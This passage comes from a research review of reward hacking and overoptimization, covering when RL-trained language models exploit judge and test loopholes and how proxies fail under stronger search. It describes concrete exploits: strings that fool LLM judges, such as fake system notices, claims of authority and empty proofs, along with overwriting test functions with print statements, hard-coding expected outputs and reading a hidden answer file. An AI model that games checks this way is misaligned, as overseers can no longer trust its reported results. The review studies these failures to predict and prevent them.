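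Before training, the researchers measured each pattern's false-positive rate, which is the share of 471 math problems on which a judge accepted the pattern as correct. They also used 4,000 samples to estimate its propensity, which is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern. Exposure is the product of the two. Each training step uses 256 answers, so the exposures below are multiplied by 256 to give the expected number of accepted exploits per step at the start of training. For example, if a pattern appears in 2 percent of answers and the judge accepts it half the time, the expected number is about 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56 per step.

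Without intervention, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every pattern received each one once. This kept a pattern's frequency independent of how readily judges accepted it.

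The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, with seven judges. Three of the runs were controls without seeded patterns. Exploitation counted as starting once wrong answers that showed the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive tests.

### Exposure and the first exploit

Exploitation began in 12 of the 33 seeded runs and in none of the controls. The table shows how many of the 12 first exploits each measure identified in advance, and how well each measure separated exploited from unexploited patterns in the 24 runs with the four main judges.

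| Measured before training | First exploits identified | Separation (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate separates the patterns almost as well as exposure does, since a policy can't gain reward from a pattern that the judge rejects. But exposure is much better for identifying which of the rewarded patterns the policy exploits first. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

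Of two judges, the one that was more accurate on ordinary answers was easier to exploit. It was 97.9 percent accurate, while the model its developers built it from was 93.3 percent accurate. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as a correct answer on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the other. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

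The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they began from only three starting policies. Stronger evidence comes from ten later runs for which Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before training. Four of these repeated an earlier run but used a rule to block one pattern. Exposure identified the first exploit in three of the four, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the two runs that blocked the original first exploit, the policy exploited a different pattern, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the earlier runs. This resembles bias substitution in edited reward models.

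In the one failed prediction, the fake system notice had the highest exposure of any pattern. The judge accepted the notice on 30 percent of problems, but it accepted 26 percent of the policy's answers overall, so the notice offered almost no advantage. Exposure does not measure how much reward the policy's other answers earn.

### Two patterns with opposite strengths

In the other six runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together appeared in 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors would rank the patterns in opposite orders. In one run, the patterns were a claim that advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer and a statement that unnamed theorems prove it.

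| | Claim of authority | Empty proof |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 2.16% | 0.39% |
| False-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Step at which exploitation began | 50 | 70 |

The judge accepted the empty proof about one and a half times as often as the claim of authority, but the policy produced the claim of authority more than five times as often. Someone who audited only the judge would have wrongly predicted that the policy would exploit the empty proof first.

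In another pair, by contrast, the policy exploited the empty proof before the fake system notice. It produced the notice slightly more often than the proof (2.0 against 1.6 percent of answers), but the judge accepted the proof three times as often. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

### Why onset scales as one over exposure

In the main runs, the step at which the first exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted exponent is −1.03, which puts onset at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and about step 68 for an exposure of 4. Lyu and colleagues explain this by saying that an exploit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards, so one that requires R rewards and receives x per step takes R/x steps. The number was only roughly fixed, since patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards when exploitation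 began.

The simple gradient model, in which an output's logit grows in proportion to its probability p times its advantage A, leads to the same scaling. For a rare output, p grows at a rate of about A·p², so it takes off after a time of about 1/(A·p₀), where p₀ is the starting probability. Under exact reweighting by the reward, p grows at a rate of A·p and takes off after about log(1/p₀)/A. Lowering p₀ from 2 to 1 percent doubles the time to takeoff in the gradient model, but lengthens it by only 18 percent under exact reweighting. Lyu and colleagues compared both kinds of formula with the 14 onsets in their main runs. In absolute value, the correlation with the onset step was 0.84 for exposure and 0.73 for a logarithmic formula. This favors the gradient model, although 14 onsets are too few to settle the matter.

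The timing formula fits less well outside the runs used to derive it. In the six two-pattern runs, exploitation began at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step, but always within the range Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Policies exploited patterns only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. They never exploited a pattern on easy problems, which the original model solved five to seven times in eight, even when the pattern's exposure was as high as 9.4.

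Part of the reason is the way GRPO computes advantages. In a group of eight answers, if a fraction q earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

This is 1.62 if the judge accepts two of the eight answers and 0.72 if it accepts five. An accepted exploit therefore changes the policy more when the judge accepts few of the other answers in its group.

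An exploit also has to do better than honest answers. The judge in the example accepted the claim of authority 61 percent of the time. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers on hard problems and 61 to 67 percent on easy ones. Such a pattern would therefore gain a lot on hard problems but nothing on average on easy ones, however often the policy produced it. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that multiplies propensity by a pattern's expected advantage over the policy's average answer. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974). The hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions, so difficulty might not be the only cause of the differences between them.

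### How a second exploit displaces the first

Exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, but not which one it ends up with. In the run in the table, the empty proof began to spread 20 steps after the claim of authority did, and had replaced it by step 300.

The same advantage calculation explains the displacement. Early in training, the judge accepts about a fifth of all answers, so both patterns score above average and gain probability. Once claims of authority fill most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches 61 percent, the rate for those claims, and they stop gaining probability. The empty proof, which the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, still scores well above average. In all six runs with a second exploit, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first.

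The higher-reward pattern must also remain in the policy's answers until then. When Lyu and colleagues ran the same pair from another starting policy, the empty proof had disappeared from the policy's answers, so it never displaced the claim of authority. An early exploit can therefore persist by crowding out a higher-reward one before the policy has sampled that one enough.

### Ease of production and complexity

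These results give only limited support to the claim that policies exploit the simplest loophole first. If the simplest loophole is the one whose output the policy already produces most readily, the claim was usually false, because propensity alone identified just 2 of the 12 first exploits. The loopholes hardly differ in most other senses of simplicity. Of the 14 patterns, 13 are a symbol, a phrase or about a sentence of text, one is a string of random characters, and none requires any work on the problem.

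One secondary result counts against average log-probability per token as a measure of simplicity. This measure favors short and repetitive strings. When Lyu and colleagues used it in place of propensity and combined it with the false-positive rate, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns with a score of 0.543, barely better than chance. The total log-probability of a pattern, which reflects how often the policy will produce the whole string, did as well as measured propensity.

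The study also covers only one policy with 1.5 billion parameters and one type of math problem, and its detectors could miss exploits outside the 14 patterns. Exploitation never occurred in the unseeded controls, so the results do not show how such patterns would arise in ordinary training.

Experimenters could separate complexity from ease of production by seeding two exploits that the starting policy produces equally often and the judge accepts equally often. One would be a fixed string, and the other would need some computation, such as a fake proof that correctly states the sum of the numbers in the question. They could measure complexity beforehand by counting how many examples the model needs to learn each exploit separately, as Marty and colleagues did for image features. If exposure alone determined the order, neither exploit would consistently come first. If the policy regularly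 exploited the fixed string first, complexity would have an effect beyond that of exposure. This could happen because rewarding a fixed string on one problem makes it more likely on every problem, while an exploit that depends on the question spreads less readily.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) come closer to this test in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, though each run had only one loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and another added a 0.5 bonus if the answer had a planted feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format.

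The researchers compared the step at which hacking began with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer had the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
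| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, features that accompanied good answers spread sooner, which is the kind of hitchhiking the Price equation describes. But the comparison does not control for how often the starting policy used each feature. Hacking never began in the two remaining combinations, blessings in instruction following and the format in health answers, and the researchers suspect those features were too rare.

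Difficulty seemed to matter more after hacking had begun. The rewarded format spread much more slowly than any other feature, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. It was also the hardest feature to produce. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the format 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time. This suggests that a hard exploit can spread slowly even after a policy has found it, but the evidence comes from one feature in one task.

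Tests of finished models show the same pattern. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played Wordle while the solution sat in a file on the same computer. The researchers hid the file at six levels of difficulty, and the hack rate fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models always hacked at the easiest level and never at any other. Hiding the file makes a successful hack both more complex and less frequent, so this test does not separate those two explanations either.

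*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) instead varies the difficulty of the honest task. When the task became harder and the loopholes stayed the same, exploit rates rose in every model, though for Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 0 to 1.8 percent. According to the paper, this is because models hack when an exploit is simpler than the honest solution. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use the same idea to detect hacking. They cut off a model's written reasoning early and check whether the model can already give an answer that earns the reward, which hacking models usually can. Both papers compare an exploit with honest work, so they provide little evidence about the order in which a policy would adopt several exploits.

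### Failed hacks, retreat and rebound

Harder tasks also make rewards for honest solutions scarcer, which can push a policy toward an exploit regardless of how complex the exploit is. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that tested their code, although the prompt never suggested it.

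Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions. In roughly the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests but included real checks, which their own programs failed. They then tried legitimate solutions, which seldom worked on these medium and hard problems. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and this soon became their main strategy.

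Print statements are the simpler exploit by almost any definition, since they are short and work on every problem. The models still tried rewriting the tests with real checks first, presumably because real tests contain such checks and pretraining data contains many of them. Exposure can explain both why the models started with real checks and why they later switched to print statements. Suppose 20 percent of early answers rewrite the tests with real checks and 1 percent of those succeed, while 1 percent of answers use print statements and always succeed. The print statements then earn five times as many rewards, although they are twenty times rarer. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase helped the models learn what would pass. The print statements may also have been present from the start and needed time to spread.

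Two further experiments support the role of scarcity. On easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while the other, which solved fewer, still returned to it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to hacking sooner.

### Predicting when hacking will dominate

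In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the first training step at which at least half of a policy's answers would be hacks. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The initial hacking rate was not enough to predict this step, since some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach it. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled for each problem.

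This does not contradict the exposure results, which compare loopholes within the same run, where all these settings are equal. The initial hacking rate also differs from exposure. In most of the 325 runs, the policy could supply its own tests, and the researchers counted dishonest attempts to do so as hacks even if they failed, although failed attempts do not earn the main reward.

SimHack simulates training without using the model's weights. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and adjusts the probabilities for all problems. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used real runs to fit the adjustments, including how a rewarded hack on one problem affects the others. Once fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, SimHack predicted the median onset for eight training setups of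 the larger model with an average error of 11.3 percent, and its ranking of the setups had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Predicting from five real runs of each setup was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67.

The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Hacking set in earlier when problems went from easy to hard than with many other orderings, possibly because the hard problems then arrive together late in training, when few correct answers compete with hacks, much as in Wu and Tang's experiments.

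In a smaller set of runs, a policy could earn the full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. Among the answers that passed only those tests, incorrect attempts at a real solution were fairly common and programs with the example outputs hard-coded were much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate training. Hard-coding probably succeeds more reliably, because an incorrect program passes the tests partly by luck. It may also spread better from one problem to another. When Deng, Bie and Ponomareva ranked problems by how strongly rewarding a hack on each one would increase hacking elsewhere, the top three all involved hard-coding or similar shortcuts. Exposure does not include this spillover, which could give an advantage to simple exploits that work on many problems.

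### Knowledge of the evaluator before visible hacking

A policy may become better at recognizing what its evaluator fails to check before it hacks often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole was to return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer.

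During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Other language models graded the replies. The grades for the three questions crossed a fixed threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103 respectively, and sustained hacking began at about step 164.

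High grades on all three questions predicted hacking before it was visible. When fewer than 5 percent of the model's answers were hacks but its grades were high, the hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37 percent. When 15 to 30 percent of its answers were hacks but its grades were low, the later hack rate averaged 25 percent. The order in which the grades rose is weak evidence that simple things come first, because the questions differ in difficulty. The questions also prompt the model to think about flaws in an evaluator, which it might not do otherwise. Good answers do not show that the model has become reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions based on what it believes its grader will reward.

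The effect depended on model size. The table shows each model's hack rate and the share of test programs on which it earned high grades for all three questions at the end of training.

| Model size | High grades on all three questions | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion parameters | 78% | 65% |

Propensities measured on a small policy may therefore be a poor guide to those of a larger one, which might discover exploits that Lyu and colleagues had to seed. Knowledge of an exploit also does not always lead to its use. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had high grades on 82 percent of programs but a hack rate of only 48 percent.

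Beigi and colleagues also changed the evaluator partway through training. They copied the model at about step 180 and continued training three copies, each with two of the three loopholes blocked. Sixty steps later, 49 to 61 percent of each copy's answers exploited the remaining loophole. For another copy, they rewarded only programs that passed the complete tests. The hack rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, but the model's grades on the questions hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking took 22 steps to resume, compared with 164 steps to begin in the original run. A low hack rate therefore doesn't show how quickly an old exploit can return.

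There is some evidence that the knowledge contributes to the hacking. Removing the internal directions associated with the three questions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed ordinary coding accuracy. The removal also increased ordinary failures on the tasks with flawed tests, so the model did not simply replace hacks with honest solutions.

### What changes in the weights

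Researchers have also looked for simplicity in how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. Any change ΔW to a weight matrix can be written as a sum,

ΔW = σ₁ · u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ · u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction in the layer's input, v, and changes the output along one direction, u. The numbers σ are the terms' strengths, largest first. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) kept only the first term for each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the original weights. On average, the resulting models performed about 99 percent as well on reasoning tests as the fully trained ones. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more terms. During reinforcement learning, the leading direction also moved along a nearly straight path, so its early movement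 could predict its later position.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on math problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The model's leading output direction changed more between steps 20 and 80 in the run that led to hacking than in a run without the loophole. The similarity between the directions at those two steps was about 0.8 on average without the loophole. In the hacking run it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

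They then restricted each update to a few directions obtained from a short period of training on clean data. Without this restriction, the proxy reward leveled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, and the model's true reward was zero after two passes through the data. With it, hacking appeared much later or not at all within 400 steps, and the true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53. This is a preliminary study of one model. Its trusted directions also come from supervised training, where Cai and colleagues did not find that a single direction dominates.

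The experiment had only one loophole, so these results do not count against the claim that policies exploit the simplest loophole first. They do suggest that the exploit required changes outside the directions in which the model first improved. But those changes need not have been more complex. The policy may have moved from a simple update that improved its math to an equally simple one that made it copy the hidden answer. Soligo and colleagues' rank-1 adapters, for example, were enough to cause emergent misalignment. Researchers could measure a hack's complexity by counting how many terms of the weight change are needed to reproduce it, and compare that number across several loopholes in the same run.

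## Experiments that increase the strength of the optimizer

Optimizing a fixed proxy harder makes its failures simpler in some cases and more complex in others. Exhaustive search for a translation model's most probable output often returns an empty string, and a similar search in image models leads to blank or blurry pictures. By contrast, larger reinforcement learning agents sometimes switch to strategies that smaller agents did not adopt, and longer reasoning can lead a language model from a simple, sensible rule to a more elaborate wrong one. The outcome depends largely on whether the added strength comes from more search by the same optimizer or from a wider range of things the optimizer can do.

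### Scaling laws for overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the best-known measurements of how a proxy fails as optimization pressure increases. Asking people to judge answers at every level of pressure would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for the policy's answers.

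The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

A larger α makes improvement faster, and a larger β makes it wear off sooner. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then found that it also fit data up to N = 60,000.

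Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, because it started from a higher gold score. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The two methods looked more alike when optimization pressure was measured by the proxy score instead of KL divergence. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

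Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended this work to the amount of preference data. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, more pressure can raise the gain in proportion to √K, as in the earlier experiments. Beyond that point, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support a larger gain. More data raises this ceiling slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37 percent.

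The experiments testing the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-N selection from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80 percent for a curve based on √M. A curve based on log M did almost as well for that proxy, but the predicted curve was clearly better for the larger ones. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

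Aouad and colleagues note that true reward also rises and then falls under direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. According to a review in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less under these algorithms than one with 1 billion. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, but Wang and colleagues report that the benefit shrinks with each round. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing returns. If their formula holds within each round, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the gold score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

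### Why the curves do not identify a feature

These curves show when a proxy fails, but not which feature the optimizer exploited, because Gao and colleagues measured the scores of answers and not properties such as length or confidence. They mention that in other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. Such answers might be unusually long or contain an unusually subtle fallacy, and the curve could look the same in both cases. Heavy-tailed error could also make the gold score fall.

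In the model of Aouad and colleagues, every answer has an independent random reward and no other properties, so no answer is simpler than any other. The model still reproduces the curves' rise with √K and predicts how the peak changes with the amount of data. It gives only an upper bound on the gain and does not explain the later decline. But if a model without features can fit these measurements, they can't show whether an optimizer prefers simple features.

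### Exact search and the empty translation

Machine translation shows more clearly what stronger search finds. A translation model assigns each possible translation a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, and this probability is a proxy for quality. The usual search method is beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. The number it keeps is the beam size.

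A larger beam searches more thoroughly but does not always give better translations. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), the best beam size ranged from 4 to about 30, depending on the languages. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne went further and used an exact search to find the most probable translation. Each added token can only lower a translation's probability, so their algorithm can safely discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

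They applied it to 2,169 English sentences using a standard English–German translation model. BLEU, the quality measure in the table, is based on overlap with a human translation, and higher scores are better.

| Search method | BLEU | Failed to find the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (beam size 1) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
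| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search thus gave good results only because it failed to find the highest-scoring translations. Two other architectures also scored the empty translation highest for more than 40 percent of sentences, and a larger, carefully tuned model did so for 25.8 percent.

The empty translation can be the most probable output because the many good translations split the probability among them. If a model gives each of the 30 tokens in a good translation a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of 0.8³⁰, or about 0.12 percent. An empty translation with a probability of 0.2 percent would be more probable, although random sampling would produce it only about once in 500 attempts. Beam search usually misses it, probably because several good opening words are each more likely than stopping immediately, so the empty translation drops out of the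 beam before later words lower the probability of the other candidates.

A perfect model could have the same problem. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. In the training data, a small fraction of examples come from a set of ten bad outputs. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would rank a bad output first even if only one example in a trillion was bad. If there were only 20 good outputs, the bad fraction would have to exceed one third for this to happen. Long sentences have more good translations, so this fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

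Searching for the most probable output can also remove errors. Yoshida and colleagues describe 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample has ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Strong search therefore favors outputs with little variety, which may be better or worse than typical ones.

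When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the output length, exact search did not make translations worse. On about half of the test sentences, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search with a beam of 10. Excluding only very short outputs was not enough, because the search then tended to return translations just above the minimum length.

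The problem also occurs in larger language models. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions in three 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. That response was empty for 70.7 percent of instructions in the original model, and for 16 percent and 7.7 percent in two fine-tuned versions, Alpaca and Guanaco. Fine-tuning on data that always contained full responses evidently reduced the problem. The non-empty responses were often good, but some just repeated part of the prompt.

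*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) lists empty and repetitive text among the known results of seeking the most probable output. Like *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026), it studies an alternative that compares candidate outputs and chooses one that agrees well with the others. In *Jam or Cream First?* (2022), a different training objective made the most probable translation easier to find and more often adequate.

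Machine translation is a counterexample to the idea that optimization always reaches simple failures first. The empty string has the shortest possible description, yet weak search does not return it. Translations become too short as the beam grows, and the empty string becomes the usual output only when the search is exhaustive.

### Image models and simple pictures

Generative image models also assign the highest likelihoods to very simple outputs. For images, likelihood usually means a probability density, which plays the same role as the probability of a text. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs often give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the house numbers, which are simpler, were not in the training data. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), images of a single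 solid color received the highest likelihoods, and complexity accounted for most of the variation in likelihood. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) finds the same bias in a newer type of model.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for images with unusually high likelihoods. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. They ran this process normally down to a chosen noise level, then switched to an approximate search for the most probable finished image. Switching earlier, when more noise remains, leaves more of the image for the search to determine.

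The images became simpler as the search gained more control. Switching to the search late gave blurry pictures, switching earlier gave cartoon-like drawings even though the training data contained no cartoons, and switching very early gave blank images. On CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than the image from the search, whatever the noise level.

Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Likelihood also had a 97 percent correlation with how well the image compressed. The correlation is probably weaker for natural images, because the 1,344 test images included six blurred versions of each photograph.

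Coding theory explains part of this, as *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) points out. A model that gives an image probability P can be used to compress the image to about −log₂ P bits, so images with short codes have high probabilities. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so saving one bit on each makes the image 2³⁰⁷² times as probable.

Ordinary samples are detailed rather than blank because detailed images vastly outnumber blank ones. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.8, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Any particular sequence with 80 heads is far less probable, but there are so many such sequences that their total probability is about 10 percent. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why sampling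 from a language model almost never gives the most probable text, which tends to be flat and repetitive.

Coding theory doesn't explain all the evidence. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked CIFAR-10 test images by the density that several kinds of model assigned to them. In four models, the ranking correlated with how well the images compressed, at 0.58 to 0.90. They then retrained three models on only the 10 percent of training images with the lowest density, which were the most complex. The new rankings still correlated with the old ones at 0.80 to 1.00. Two of the three models kept much the same ranking even after training on a single complex image.

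These models were trained on complex images and still favored simple ones, so the preference can't just reflect what was common in the data. Two of the three models didn't have it before training. The cause is unknown. Lu and colleagues tested one proposed explanation, that simple datasets score highly because their pixel values vary less. Adding faint noise to the house numbers barely changed this variance but eliminated their scoring advantage. Another model, DINOv2, showed a clear preference for simple images among larger photographs but not among CIFAR-10 images.

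Results about likelihood may not carry over to learned rewards. Probabilities must sum to one, so a model with a billion equally good outputs has to give each a tiny probability, and a rare bad output can easily be more probable than any one of them. A reward model, by contrast, can give all billion a high score. Strong optimization of a reward therefore leads to simple outputs only if the reward model overrates them.

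### Larger agents and sudden shifts

Making an agent more capable is different from searching longer with the same model. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the video game Riverraid. In each setting, they varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

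The true reward fell as capability increased for five of the nine proxies. For four of these, it fell suddenly when the agent adopted a different kind of behavior, a shift that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The table describes two of these four, followed by the one proxy whose true reward fell without a phase transition.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Smaller agents | Larger agents |
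|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merging onto a highway | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Merge, slowing other cars slightly | Stop and never merge |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Impose restrictions later | Impose restrictions before infections are visible |
| Blood sugar | Counts health risk instead of the patient's costs | Give less insulin | Give more insulin, at a higher total cost |

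The highway strategy works because a few stopped cars barely affect the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is about to merge. If it merges, all ten might travel at 20 meters per second. If it stops, the other nine might travel at 25, which raises the average to 22.5 even though the tenth car never arrives.

These failures don't consistently become simpler or more complex as the optimizer gets stronger. Stopping a car is simpler than merging, but only the larger networks adopted it, so a simple behavior can be hard for training to find. This may be because the benefit of stopping depends on how many other cars respond. Restricting people before an outbreak is visible is more complex than reacting to it, and the change in insulin is a matter of degree.

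Pan and colleagues also increased capability by training agents for longer. In Riverraid, this at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, but then the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. They also gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration, which left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. With another Riverraid proxy, however, which rewarded staying alive without shooting, larger agents flew better and earned more true reward.

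The sudden shifts were hard to detect by comparing agents' actions. The researchers tried to identify harmful policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted policy. For the highway proxy based on average speed, the detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.71 at separating harmful policies from acceptable ones, where 0.5 is chance.

These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected overoptimization. But they compared only two policies, one five times the size of the other, and both could already write many kinds of answers. A very small traffic network might be unable to represent some strategies. Gao and colleagues also warned that their scaling laws might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

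### Longer reasoning and misleading features

A language model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers usually improves the answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse, using nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

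One task was to predict 500 students' grades from facts such as their hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. When asked to reason for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate.

Errors also grew with longer reasoning in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, but they shrank in Qwen3-32B and showed no clear trend in several other models. Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely corrected the problem. The models probably lacked information about which features mattered, and longer reasoning gave them more chances to guess.

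In another task, the researchers described two objects, such as an apple and an orange, then inserted irrelevant probabilities or computer code before asking how many objects there were. On prompts with irrelevant probabilities, Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with long reasoning. Its written reasoning showed attempts to use all the information in the prompt.

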